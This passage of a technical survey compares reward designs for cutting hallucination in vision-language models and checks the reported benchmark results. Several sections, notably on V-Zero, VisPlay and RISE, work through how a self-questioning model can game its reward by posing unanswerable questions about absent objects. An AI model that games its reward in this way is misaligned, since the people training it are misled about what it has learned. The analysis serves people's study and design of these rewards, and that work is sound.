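The test works better when the answer depends on precise visual details and is hard to guess. If the question were how many cups are white, "two cups are white" would fail. The plots of labelled points that Ye and colleagues generated would suit this reward, because a model almost never guesses their answers correctly. Even then, a description could include invented details that the question does not ask about.

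### Confidence with and without the image

If a model ignores the image, taking the image away should change its predictions very little. Xu's penalty for answers that stay the same when video frames are shuffled uses this idea, and Hou, Li and colleagues, in *VES-RFT*, apply it to the model's uncertainty. For a question such as "Is there a chair in the image?", they compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model sees the image with those when it does not. They measure uncertainty as entropy:

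$$H=-p_{\mathrm{yes}}\log_2 p_{\mathrm{yes}}-p_{\mathrm{no}}\log_2 p_{\mathrm{no}}$$

The signal is the drop in the entropy of the model's answer that the image causes. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 50% without the image and 90% with it, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a drop of 0.53. For captions, the method makes a similar calculation for each of the 80 MSCOCO object classes.

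The drop is just as large when the model becomes 90% sure of a chair that isn't there. An image can change a model's mind and still mislead it. *VES-RFT* acknowledges that the signal does not guarantee correctness, and adds a second reward of equal weight that checks the output. For yes/no questions, this reward is 1 if the answer matches the label. For captions it is

$$r=1-\mathrm{CHAIR}_i-\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$$

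with negative values raised to 0. For a single caption, $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ is either 0 or 1, so the formula gives 1 to a caption without absent objects and 0 to every other caption. Like precision, it ignores omissions and so favours short captions.

On LLaVA-7B, the combined method reduced CHAIR's caption rate by 12.8 points and its object rate by 1.8 points. POPE accuracy rose by 4.92 points, from 82.0% to 87.0%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, POPE accuracy rose from 84.8% to 88.9%.

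The F1 scores reported for Qwen2.5-VL-7B cannot be right. Half of POPE's questions have the answer yes, so an accuracy of 84.8% implies an F1 of at least 82%, but the paper gives 70.9% before training and 85.6% after it. The improvement would therefore look far larger in F1 than in accuracy.

These results don't show that the entropy signal works without a reference, because the objective's correctness check uses MSCOCO's object annotations and POPE-style labels. Hou and colleagues nevertheless describe the objective as free of human annotations. The check also applies the same scoring rules in training and testing. This weakens the evidence in the same way as testing with the judge that supplied the reward, although they present it as a protection against reward hacking.

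### Visual forgetting

A model can read an image correctly at the start of its trace and lose track of it later. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, call this visual forgetting. They interrupted three reasoning models at different points and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose early in the trace and then levelled off or fell. On HallusionBench and MMStar, it ended more than two points below its peak. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern by making the model write different traces, whereas Tian, Zou and colleagues cut the same trace short.

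GPT-5 sorted the errors of one of the models, Vision-R1, by main cause and attributed 55% to perception and 33% to logic. Tian and colleagues counted an error as recoverable if the model gave the correct answer at any earlier interruption. This measure is generous because a model that keeps answering has many chances to be right by luck. When the model was interrupted just once, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through, only 4.5% to 8.8% of errors were recoverable.

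The attention measurements fit the same explanation. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when a model computes the next one. In an example from Vision-R1, the share of attention on image tokens fell almost to zero as the trace grew longer. This drop alone does not prove that the model needed to attend to the image again, since it may already have described the image in the trace.

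Tian and colleagues ran a stronger test by inserting the image again at four points in the trace, which raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points. Inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back" helped less. On HallusionBench, Vision-R1 scored 49.5% normally, 50.5% with the inserted sentences and 51.8% with the repeated images. Forgetting the image therefore causes some errors, but the gains are too small to support the paper's description of it as the fundamental cause.

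### Testing perception partway through the trace

To reduce forgetting, Tian and colleagues developed Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO), which tests the model's perception at several points in each rollout:

1. Before training, GPT-5 writes 20 short claims about each image, ten true and ten false. It does not see the question, so the model can't easily judge the claims from its own reasoning.
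2. The model writes a normal rollout.
3. The program picks 20 random points in the trace, called anchors. At each one, it cuts the trace short, adds a claim and has the model judge the claim with a single word, yes or no.
4. The reward is a weighted share of correct judgements.

If $s_k$ is 1 for a correct judgement at anchor $k$ and 0 for an incorrect one, $a_k$ is the anchor's position and $T$ is the length of the trace, then

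$$R_{\mathrm{perc}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=\exp\!\Big(1.5\,\frac{a_k}{T}\Big)$$

Later anchors get more weight because forgetting gets worse over time. If a trace has one anchor 20% of the way through and another at 80%, their weights are 1.35 and 3.32. A model then scores 0.71 if it judges only the later claim correctly and 0.29 if it judges only the earlier one correctly.

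If the answer is correct, the total reward adds 0.1 times the perception score to the rewards for the answer and the format. Without this condition, a model could raise its perception score by writing a trace too short for forgetting to occur. The update applies to the trace and not to the inserted judgements, so it reinforces reasoning that leaves the model still able to read the image.

On HallusionBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.0% before training, 53.2% after ordinary GRPO and 57.4% after VAPO. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 59.2% to 60.4% with GRPO and to 63.9% with VAPO. These scores should be compared only with each other, because the same untrained models score much higher in the PaLMR results.

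Several further experiments support the explanation that VAPO improves perception during reasoning:

- Late in the trace, the untrained model judged claims little better than chance. The trained model stayed at about 90% throughout.
- Turning the claims into extra training questions for ordinary GRPO raised the average on six benchmarks by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.0 points when VAPO used the same number of claims as anchors.
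- Claims that the model could judge without the image produced a smaller gain than visual ones, with an average of 49.8% against 52.5%.

The method also adds little time to training because each judgement needs just one word. Training took 19 hours and 14 minutes, 28 minutes longer than GRPO, and writing the claims took another 38 minutes.

VAPO does use reference information about the image, since GPT-5 labels each claim as true or false. People who checked a sample agreed with about 97% of the labels. In another version, the model being trained writes and labels its own claims. On a smaller training set, this version scored 55.1% on HallusionBench, compared with 55.5% with GPT-5's claims and 51.2% for GRPO. Outside labels therefore seem less important than the tests, although claims the model writes itself share its blind spots.

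A correct judgement is better evidence of perception than high confidence, because a judgement can be wrong. But it tests only the inserted claim, not the trace. A model could hallucinate a teapot in its trace and then correctly confirm the inserted claim that the cup on the left is blue. VAPO would give full credit for that judgement and would not penalise the teapot.

### Rewarding steps that raise confidence in the answer

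*PDCR*, short for Perception-Decomposed Confidence Reward, scores the steps of the trace itself. After each step, it measures how much the step changed the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer $a^*$:

$$g_k=\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid I,q,h_{\le k})-\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid I,q,h_{<k})$$

Here $I$ is the image, $q$ the question and $h_{\le k}$ the trace up to and including step $k$. A positive $g_k$ means step $k$ made the correct answer more likely. The score for a step also includes the discounted gains from later steps.

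The method then separates perception steps from reasoning steps by comparing the probability of each step's words given the real image with their probability given a blank white one. Steps whose words depend heavily on the image count as perception and the rest as reasoning, with a cut-off that adapts to each trace. *PDCR* normalises the scores of the two groups separately, so large gains from one kind of step don't hide differences among steps of the other kind. These normalised scores make up 30% of the advantage, and the final answer makes up the other 70%.

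The separation is approximate, agreeing with GPT-5's labels for about 76% of steps. Blurring the image or covering it with noise works about as well as using a white image. Rotating it by 90 degrees reduces agreement to 66%, probably because the model can still read a rotated image.

The confidence gain measures whether a step helps the model reach the answer, not whether the step is true. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, "yes", a probability of 60%. It writes "two cups are white", which is false but raises the probability to 75%, and then "one cup is blue", which is true and raises it to 95%. The gains are 0.22 and 0.24, almost the same, because both steps support the right conclusion. An invented teapot that doesn't affect the answer has a gain of about zero, as does a true remark about the table.

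The measured reduction in hallucination is very small. On HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 74.9% before training, 75.6% with GRPO and 76.0% with *PDCR*. An earlier confidence reward that treated all steps alike scored 75.5%. If the test used all 1,129 questions, *PDCR*'s lead over GRPO is about five questions. The average over seven benchmarks rose slightly more, from 58.3% to 59.1%.

### Rewarding attention to the image

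If models hallucinate when they stop attending to the image, a reward could encourage more attention to it. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 70% of hallucinations in its case study appeared just after moments of high uncertainty, often at words such as "however". At these points, the model gave little attention to the image. The difference between grounded and hallucinated words was clearest in layers 11 to 20 of the network.

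Their reward targets those layers and moments. Whenever the entropy of the next token exceeds a threshold, the program computes $S_t$, the average share of attention that goes to image tokens in layers 11 to 20. The token then earns

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0.4 & \text{if } S_t\ge\tau_{\mathrm{high}}\\ 0.2 & \text{if } \tau_{\mathrm{mid}}\le S_t<\tau_{\mathrm{high}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

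where the two values of $\tau$ are fixed thresholds. The reward for a rollout is the average over its uncertain tokens, plus a bonus for high attention to the image across the whole trace and all layers. A filter ignores attention that covers too few image tokens, but nothing checks that the model attends to the right part of the image or describes it correctly.

The full method, V-STAR (unrelated to the V* benchmark), also trains the model to pause and check its work. In the ablation study on MMHal, where a higher score means less hallucination, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 3.50 before training, 3.81 with a reward for the answer, 3.92 with the attention reward and 3.99 with the checking method alone. Combining the last two gave 4.12. The attention reward by itself added 0.11 over the answer reward. It had a clearer effect on RealWorldQA, where accuracy rose from 69.7% to 71.7%.

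With both parts, accuracy on the three POPE splits was 4 to 7 points higher than before training. On HallusionBench it rose from 60.3% to 62.3%, but two other reasoning models scored higher. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the attention reward.

Tian and colleagues compared their method, VAPO, with a simpler variant that replaced its perception score with the share of attention that went to the image, averaged over all layers. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 51.6% with GRPO, 51.8% with the attention reward and 56.0% with VAPO. On HallusionBench, the attention reward gained 1.6 points over GRPO, while VAPO gained 4.2. Qian and colleagues' more selective attention reward may work better, but attention to an object, like an accurate bounding box, doesn't show that the model read the object correctly.

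### Self-scoring compared with outside tools

SR-MCR, which also uses signals from the model's own output, directly compares self-scoring with external tools. Self-scoring raised accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge and reasoning, but lowered scores on hallucination and grounding. A likely reason is that a model can often recognise sound reasoning about a subject it knows, but if it has misread an image, it will probably misread it again when checking its work.

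SR-MCR, which its paper calls "label-free", doesn't need anyone to label the new training images. But it uses an object detector, and object detectors usually learn from photographs in which people have drawn and named boxes around objects, so the method still depends on human labels from an earlier dataset.

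## Rewards for questions the image can answer

Some models write questions as well as answers. A question with a false premise, such as "What colour is the teapot?" about a photograph with no teapot, can lead the model to make up an answer.

When a model asks itself a question the image can't answer, it may invent an answer. Some models break a problem into sub-questions within one response, and later steps can build on the invented answer. Others write questions for their own training, and the invented answer can become the label that earns a reward. Users also ask questions with false premises, which the model can't control, but training can teach it to ask better questions itself.

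### Sub-questions within a response

Amjith's self-questioning model receives a reward of +1 if its response includes at least one answered sub-question and a correct final answer, and −1 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on the content of the sub-questions or whether their answers are correct.

Amjith trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B this way on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that often require outside knowledge. Amjith also trained a second model to answer directly, using the same data and algorithm. On 500 test questions, accuracy was 46.8% before training, 51.6% with direct answers and 52.2% with self-questioning. The sub-questions therefore added 0.6 points, or three more correct answers.

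The self-questioning model correctly answered 69 questions that the untrained model got wrong, but missed 42 that the untrained model got right. It improved at counting and at identifying materials, but got worse at simple tasks such as naming colours. Amjith suggests that each unnecessary step is another chance to make an error that carries over into later steps. In many cases, though, the model got the sub-answer right but reworded it in the final answer, and the string match rejected the new wording.

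The drop in score was clearer on CLEVR's simple shapes, where the model trained on A-OKVQA scored 97.6% when it answered directly and 81.0% when it wrote sub-questions first. Some sub-questions also added nothing. Given "What sport is being played?", the model might ask "What activity are the people doing?" and then "What game is this?"

A reward for the sub-questions themselves would have to check at least four things:

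- **The premise.** Everything the question takes for granted must be in the image. "What colour is the teapot?" fails this test, but "Is there a teapot?" passes because it assumes nothing.
- **Whether the image can settle it.** "How old is the blue cup?" is about a real object, but the photograph doesn't show its age.
- **Whether it adds anything.** The answer should supply a fact that the model needs and has not already stated.
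- **The sub-answer.** A good question can still get a false answer, so the reward also has to check the answer as a visual claim.

Rewarding the number of good sub-questions would encourage the model to pad its list, while rewarding the proportion that are good would encourage it to ask a single safe one. Rewards for visual claims face the same conflict between precision and coverage. Amjith did not test a reward of this kind and measured only accuracy, so the effect of self-questioning on hallucination is unknown.

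### Models that write their own training questions

In the second setting, researchers start with images that have no questions or labels. One copy of a model, the questioner, writes questions about them, and another copy, the solver, learns to answer them. A typical round has four steps:

1. The questioner writes questions about an image.
2. The solver answers each question several times.
3. The solver's most common answer becomes the label. This is called majority voting.
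4. Further training rewards the solver for giving that answer.

Suppose the questioner asks for the colour of a teapot that isn't in the image, and six of the solver's ten answers are "white". The label is then "white", and training rewards the solver for describing a teapot that doesn't exist. Training with correct labels can still reward a response that includes invented details, but the answer itself has to be right.

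The questioner's reward usually depends on the solver's agreement rate $c$, the share of its answers that match the most common one. If $c$ is close to 1, the question is probably too easy for the solver to learn from. Researchers therefore reward questions on which the solver's answers disagree, but the answers can disagree because the question is hard or because it has no answer.

*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses

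$$r=\max\big(0,\;1-|2c-1|-\lambda s\big)$$

where $s$ is the share of the questions in the group that have similar wording, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for repetition. The first part equals $2\min(c,1-c)$. It is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when they all do. Apart from repetition, the only other check is that the question has the right tags around it.

*EvoLMM* (Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) measures disagreement by the entropy $H$ of five answers:

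$$r=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(H-0.90)^2}{2\times 0.35^2}\right)$$

The table shows what this formula gives for different answers to the teapot question, using natural logarithms.

| Five answers | Entropy | Questioner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| All "white" | 0 | 0.04 |
| Three "white", one "silver", one "blue" | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Two "white" and three other colours | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Five different colours | 1.61 | 0.13 |

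The reward discourages questions that produce completely random answers, but the questioner still gets almost the maximum reward if the solver moderately prefers one invented colour. The solver's reward also grows with the share of answers that match its own, so "white", the most common answer, earns more than "silver" or "blue".

Thawakar and colleagues report that early questions were often generic or weakly related to the image. About 200 steps into training, the questioner wrote "Count the shapes" for a bar chart, and the solver's answers were "2", "D", "Yes", "C" and "2". Later questions were more specific, but the paper's failure cases still include vague ones, such as "Which trend is overall the most stable?"

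### Testing V-Zero's rule on an absent teapot

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *V-Zero*, add a second signal. The questioner writes a quick answer along with its question, and the solver then reasons step by step and answers ten times. The reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(c,1-c) & \text{if the majority answer matches the quick answer}\\ 0.5\,c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The second branch rewards questions for which careful reasoning appears to correct a first guess. According to the paper, this design prevents reward hacking because nonsensical questions produce inconsistent answers, so $c$ is low and the second branch gives little reward.

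The rule is easy to test with a yes/no question, although V-Zero requires four options. For example, the questioner might ask "Is the teapot full?" about the photograph of cups.

| Solver's ten answers | $c$ | Reward if the quick answer matches | Reward if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 yes, 5 no | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 yes, 4 no | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 8 yes, 2 no | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 yes | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |

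The highest possible reward is 0.5, and the teapot question can earn it in either branch. If the quick answer matches the majority, the reward is highest when the solver is guessing, a case that the paper's argument about low $c$ doesn't cover. If the quick answer differs, the reward is highest when the solver gives the same made-up answer every time, which can happen if it answers as if teapots are always full. A clear question that both copies always answer correctly, such as "Is the cup on the left blue?", earns no reward.

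With four options, $c$ can fall only slightly lower. If the solver guesses at random, the most likely split of ten answers is four, three, two and one. The reward is then 0.4 if the quick answer matches the majority and 0.2 if it differs. Even a reward of 0.2 can reinforce the question, because GRPO compares each question only with the others in its group, and V-Zero uses groups of four. If the other three questions earn 0, the teapot question has an advantage of about +1.73 whether its reward is 0.4 or 0.2.

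V-Zero then trains the solver on questions with agreement between 0.3 and 0.8. With ten answers and four options, the most common answer always gets at least three votes, so the lower limit removes few meaningless questions, if any.

The rule therefore doesn't prevent this kind of reward hacking, though we can't infer from this how often it happens. Wang and colleagues report that the share of questions in the right format rose from 64.9% to 99.8% and that a judge model rated later questions as harder, but they don't report how many questions the image could answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the solver's average on six benchmarks rose from 49.9% to 51.9%. Replacing the two-branch reward with $\min(c,1-c)$ alone lowered the final averages by 0.6 points on general benchmarks and 0.8 on mathematical ones.

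### Adding a supervisor

In *RISE*, Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward based on disagreement and no check on the questions. The share of questions that were valid and had a correct label fell below 10%. For the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell to about 30%. Many questions asked for estimates of quantities that can't be determined from a single image. Such questions easily produce disagreement because the solver's guesses vary.

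RISE uses the current solver as a supervisor. It judges whether each question is well formed, relates to the image, can be answered from the image alone and matches the skill that the questioner declared for it, such as counting or logical reasoning. If the format is correct, the questioner's reward is

$$r=\min(c,1-c)+0.2\,v+0.2\,b$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the supervisor accepts the question and 0 if not, and $b$ is a bonus for skills that recent questions have covered less than average. A question in the wrong format earns −1.

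The formula still lets the questioner earn a high reward just by confusing the solver, although the paper says it no longer can. If the skill bonus is zero, a question about the absent teapot that splits the solver evenly earns 0.5 even if the supervisor rejects it, while a valid question about the cups earns only 0.3 if nine of ten answers agree. Multiplying the first term by $v$ would fix this.

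The stronger protection is a filter that RISE applies afterwards, when it builds the solver's training set. The filter removes every question the supervisor rejected, and every remaining question whose majority answer the supervisor marks as wrong. An unanswerable question can therefore earn the questioner a reward but still be kept out of the solver's training set.

Xu and colleagues tested the supervisor on Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the skill bonus. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The untrained model scored 48.2%.

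| Training steps | Without supervisor | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.4% | 50.6% |
| 40 | 50.4% | 51.7% |
| 60 | 44.9% | 51.7% |

In these runs, training switched between the questioner and the solver every five steps. When it switched every 20 steps, the model without a supervisor still scored 50.0% at the end. Faster switching probably lets the questioner exploit the solver's weaknesses sooner. On Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the supervisor from the full method lowered the score by only 1.2 points and caused no collapse.

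Judged against Qwen3.5-Plus as a reference, the supervisor rejected about 90% of bad examples during the training of Qwen3-VL-8B, and about 70% of the examples it rejected were bad. Although it missed only about 10% of bad examples, they can make up a larger share of the examples that remain. If half of 100 examples are bad, the supervisor removes 45 of them along with about 19 good ones, leaving 31 good examples and five bad ones, so 14% of the remaining set is bad. The same model is both supervisor and solver, so if it detects a teapot that isn't in the image, it may approve both the question and the answer.

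### Computing the answer from a record of the image

Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, replace the vote with a calculation. Their method, VQS, uses a copy of the model as a parser to convert each image into a structured record. For a photograph, the record lists objects, attributes, positions and relations. A fixed program then writes a question from the record and computes the answer. If the record lists one blue cup and three white ones, the program can write the question "How many cups are white?" and compute the answer, three. The model rewords the question, but the answer stays the same.

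A question must pass three checks before the solver trains on it:

- **The claim checker** looks at the image and answers yes or no to each fact that the program used, such as "this cup is white". One "no" removes the question.
- **The blind gate** gives the question to the model four times without the image, and removes it if more than half of the answers are correct. This targets language shortcuts, but four guesses make a rough test. If the model guesses at random on a yes/no question, the gate will remove it about 31% of the time.
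- **The difficulty band** has the solver answer eight times with the image, and keeps the question only if some answers are correct and some are wrong.

The difficulty band compares the solver's answers with the computed answer, not with one another. VQS also has no questioner that learns to raise a reward by causing disagreement. A question about the teapot's colour can arise only if the parser reports a teapot that isn't in the image and the claim checker then confirms it.

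To compare label sources, human raters checked answers to 500 questions about photographs, charts, diagrams and infographics. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Source of the label | Questions kept | Correct among those kept | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 92.0% | 76.4% | 351 | 109 |
| Model judge | 90.8% | 82.2% | 373 | 81 |
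| VQS | 76.0% | 94.4% | 359 | 21 |

The three methods produced a similar number of correct labels, but VQS produced far fewer wrong ones. About 24% of majority-vote labels and 18% of model-judge labels were wrong, compared with 6% for VQS.

The parser also learns from the claim checker. It produces four records of each image, and each record's score is the share of its claims that the checker confirms. The best record becomes a training example if it contains at least four claims and scores at least 0.1 above the average of the four records. This training raised the share of correct claims in the records from 80.8% to 87.6%, according to a manual check of 150 samples.

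Scoring records by their share of correct claims could favour short ones, just as scoring a reasoning trace by precision can. Completeness doesn't seem to have suffered here. Measured against human annotations, the parser's F1 score, which also penalises omissions, rose by 5.0 to 7.4 points on photographs, charts and diagrams.

Omissions from the record can still produce wrong answers. If the record misses one of the white cups, the count will be wrong even if every recorded fact is true. In one example from the paper, the record stopped before the chart's highest values, so the sum of the three highest was wrong. The claim checker rejected the question, but only because it marked three of the recorded values as wrong.

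VQS's checker and parser are copies of the same model, so Heakl and colleagues tested whether they make the same mistakes. They mixed 247 deliberately false claims with the parser's own, and the checker rejected 244 of the false ones. They also had four other models judge the claims. Of the claims the checker had accepted, at least two of these models rejected 26.7% of those about arrows in diagrams, 8.3% of those about chart values, and none of those about whether an object exists. The checker therefore seems most reliable at judging whether an object is in the image.

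On ten benchmarks, VQS raised the average score of Qwen3-VL-2B from 59.2% to 62.4%. Removing one check at a time lowered the average to 60.9% without the claim checker, 61.8% without the blind gate and 62.1% without the difficulty band. With an untrained parser, the solver scored 58.0%, which is below its starting score of 59.2%. The researchers suggest that this is because 13.2% of the parser's answers were wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because several methods that use majority voting improved the same model slightly, even though their labels are wrong more often. A wrong label may change the solver less when it matches the answer the solver already tends to give.

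VQS still trains the solver with an answer-only reward, so nothing checks its reasoning trace.

### Effects on hallucination benchmarks

Neither V-Zero, RISE nor VQS was tested on a dedicated hallucination benchmark. VisPlay reports the largest changes, on HallusionBench:

| Model | Before training | Untrained questioner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.8% | 64.9% | 91.8% | 95.0% | 90.5% |
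| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.9% | 78.1% | 80.3% | 67.7% | 92.3% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 87.2% | 57.8% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 74.6% |

He and colleagues conclude that the method makes models more robust to hallucination, but the table is weak evidence for this. As in the Vision-SR1 results, the untrained 3B model scored below chance, so part of its gain probably comes from giving readable answers. The table's scores above 90% are also far higher than newer models' scores in other studies. The 7B model's score fell by 13 points in one round and rose by 25 in the next, and MiMo-VL finished 13 points below where it started. The judge model that marked the answers was told to be "lenient and inclusive".

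Meanwhile, the share of correct training labels, estimated using another model, fell from 72% in the first round to 65% in the second and 61% in the third. The researchers attribute the decline to harder questions and acknowledge that they cannot definitively verify the model-generated data.

EvoLMM raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's POPE score from 87.6 to 88.4, a gain too small on that benchmark to conclude much from. The training images were charts, diagrams and geometric figures, whereas POPE uses photographs, so any real improvement must have transferred from a different kind of image.

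The closest evidence from VQS is a breakdown by question type. The solver gained 7.4 points on questions about differences between chart values and 5.8 on questions about connections in diagrams. It lost 0.2 points on questions about whether an object is present, which Heakl and colleagues attribute to the original model already answering such questions reliably.

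## Rewards for valid reasoning steps

Rewards for visual claims test whether a step describes the image correctly. Checking whether the step follows from earlier ones requires a separate test, because a model can reason validly from a misreading of the image or state something true that the earlier steps don't support.

Suppose the question is how many cups are in the photograph of one blue cup and three white ones. One trace miscounts and then adds correctly, while another makes a true observation and then gives the answer without showing how it follows.

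| Trace | Step | True of the image? | Follows from earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscount | Two cups are white and one is blue. | No | (observation) |
| Miscount | Two plus one is three, so there are three cups. | No | Yes |
| Leap | The blue cup stands at the left end of the row. | Yes | (observation) |
| Leap | So there are four cups. | Yes | No |

A good reward would penalise the miscount and the leap, but not the addition or the remark about the blue cup. Penalising the addition as well would count one error twice and discourage correct arithmetic. An answer-only reward instead discourages the addition, because that trace ends in the wrong answer, and reinforces the leap, because that trace ends in the right one.

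Checking visual claims doesn't ensure that the reasoning is valid. Kancheti and colleagues split each trace into sentences and have a vision-language judge check them against the image. The judge skips sentences that contain only arithmetic or planning, partly to save computation, and it would accept "there are four cups" if the image shows four.

### Scoring steps against a reference chain

*Genesis* trains on edited images, each with a reference chain of reasoning. The chain observes the whole scene, identifies the key elements, carries out the task (such as counting) and concludes. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, helps to score each response from 0 to 1 on three criteria:

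- **Logical validity** ($u_{\log}$) measures whether the conclusion of each step follows from what came before.
- **Completeness** ($u_{\mathrm{comp}}$) measures how much of the reference chain the response covers.
- **Process consistency** ($u_{\mathrm{con}}$) measures whether neighbouring steps avoid contradictions and circular reasoning.

For completeness, a program pairs reference steps with similar steps in the response, keeping both in their original order. It then averages the similarities, counting each unmatched reference step as zero. The full reward is

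$$R=\alpha_{\mathrm{ans}}R_{\mathrm{ans}}+\alpha_{\mathrm{rub}}\big(\beta_{\log}u_{\log}+\beta_{\mathrm{comp}}u_{\mathrm{comp}}+\beta_{\mathrm{con}}u_{\mathrm{con}}\big)+\alpha_{\mathrm{fmt}}R_{\mathrm{fmt}}$$

The $\alpha$ weights sum to one, as do the $\beta$ weights. The paper gives no values for them, only the order $\alpha_{\mathrm{ans}}>\alpha_{\mathrm{rub}}>\alpha_{\mathrm{fmt}}$, so if the format scores are equal, a correct answer with worthless reasoning always earns more than a wrong answer with perfect reasoning.

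The validity score should handle both traces about the cups correctly, accepting the addition and rejecting the leap. But Qwen3-32B is a text-only model, so it can't check the count against the image. Only the completeness score could detect the miscount, and "two cups are white" may look very similar to "three cups are white". Completeness also doesn't account for extra steps, so a remark about an invented teapot doesn't lower that score.

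*Genesis* compares this reward with an answer-only one on Qwen3-VL-32B, using the same data and computing budget:

| Benchmark | Before training | Answer-only reward | With step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista | 63.5% | 66.2% | 68.5% |
| EMMA | 38.1% | 45.2% | 46.5% |
| MMMU | 68.2% | 75.2% | 75.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 66.4% | 66.5% |
| MathVista | 82.9% | 82.2% | 82.4% |

Step scores helped most on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning. On the other tests, nearly all the improvement came from the new data and the answer reward. The paper doesn't test the three criteria separately.

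The paper credits the step scores with making the model more robust to hallucination because the 32B model scores 74.6% on HallusionBench, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5. However, the 32B model scored 75.0% before training. The 4B and 8B versions gained 1.3 and 0.8 points, but those gains can't be attributed to the step scores without an answer-only run on this benchmark for comparison.

### Sound reasoning that differs from the reference

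The main objection to a reference chain is that most problems have more than one good solution. Suppose the reference steps are to look at the row, count the white cups, count the blue cup and add. A response with the two counts swapped is just as good, but the pairing must preserve order, so one of the counts goes unmatched. If matching steps have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, the response's completeness is 0.75.

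Even a small weight on completeness can lead training to discourage a correct solution because it is uncommon. If four correct rollouts differ only in completeness, with three scoring 1 and the uncommon one scoring 0.75, GRPO's normalisation gives the uncommon one an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58, whatever the weight.

*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) scores the same trace against each reference solution on science and mathematics problems with several valid solutions, and finds that the scores can differ substantially. Its remedy is to write several references for each problem and give a high score to any trace close to one of them. This helps only with solution routes that the references include.

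*Genesis* also offers indirect evidence. Training its 32B model to imitate the reference chains before reinforcement learning hurt results on math-heavy benchmarks. According to the paper, imitation made the model follow the annotated chains too rigidly and explore fewer alternatives. The completeness score rewards resemblance to the same kind of chain, so it could have a similar but milder effect.

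### Judging the trace without a reference

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL-RL*, avoid the problem by giving the judge no reference chain. Gemini 2.5 Pro makes three yes-or-no decisions about each trace:

- **Logical coherence** ($d_1$): the setup of the problem is right, and the steps contain no contradictions, fallacies or calculation errors.
- **Factual grounding** ($d_2$): no claim contradicts the image, the question or, where neither settles the matter, general knowledge.
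- **Answer consistency** ($d_3$): the final answer follows from the trace.

Each is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Their average is the thinking reward, which enters the total as

$$R=0.9\,\Big(R_{\mathrm{judge}}\cdot\frac{d_1+d_2+d_3}{3}\cdot R_{\mathrm{answer}}\Big)+0.1\,R_{\mathrm{format}}$$

$R_{\mathrm{judge}}$ is 1 if the model correctly decides, before answering, whether the question needs reasoning at all.

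The formula averages the three decisions before taking the product, so it is more lenient than the logical "and" that Shu and colleagues describe, which would give a reward only when everything is correct. The leap to four cups fails on coherence, but if it passes the other two checks, it still gets 0.7. In a group of four with one sound rollout and two wrong ones, the rewards are 1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, and the leap has an advantage of about +0.58. The formula also gives no credit for good steps in a response with a wrong answer, so it can't keep the addition after the miscount from being penalized.

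The instructions to the judge don't separate truth from validity cleanly either. The coherence check fails a trace that mistakes a diameter for a radius, even though that is a misreading of the image, so a trace can lose two of the three points for one mistake. Taken literally, the grounding rule also fails a trace whether it accepts or rejects a false premise in the question. If the question mentions a teapot that isn't in the image, accepting the teapot contradicts the image, and denying it contradicts the question.

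With the 8B model SAIL-VL2, the thinking reward beat an answer-only reward by 1.6 to 3.2 points on four reasoning benchmarks. Two of these also appear in the tests of other design choices:

| Reward | MathVision | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Full method | 49.4% | 63.8% |
| Scores added instead of multiplied | 46.1% | 60.7% |
| Scores from 0 to 1 instead of yes or no | 47.5% | 59.4% |
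| Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge | 48.4% | 62.7% |

Adding the scores did worse than not judging the reasoning trace at all, and continuous scores had no clear benefit. Shu and colleagues suggest that a judge can't reliably tell reasoning worth 0.7 from reasoning worth 0.8, and that this noise makes training less stable. *Genesis* also uses continuous scores, so it may have the same weakness.

With the open-weight judge, the method kept only about half of its gain over the answer-only reward. The paper calls the method robust to the choice of judge, but it compares the judges with a baseline that scores 27.6% on MathVision, which makes the differences between them look small. Changing the weights of the three decisions shifted results by at most half a point.

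SAIL-RL also claims a substantial reduction in hallucination. It scores 61.5% on HallusionBench, compared with 58.3% for a version that always reasons before answering. This comparison tests the reward for deciding when to reason, and suggests that skipping the trace on easy visual questions avoids some errors. It does not test whether the thinking reward makes traces more accurate.

### Checking each sentence against evidence

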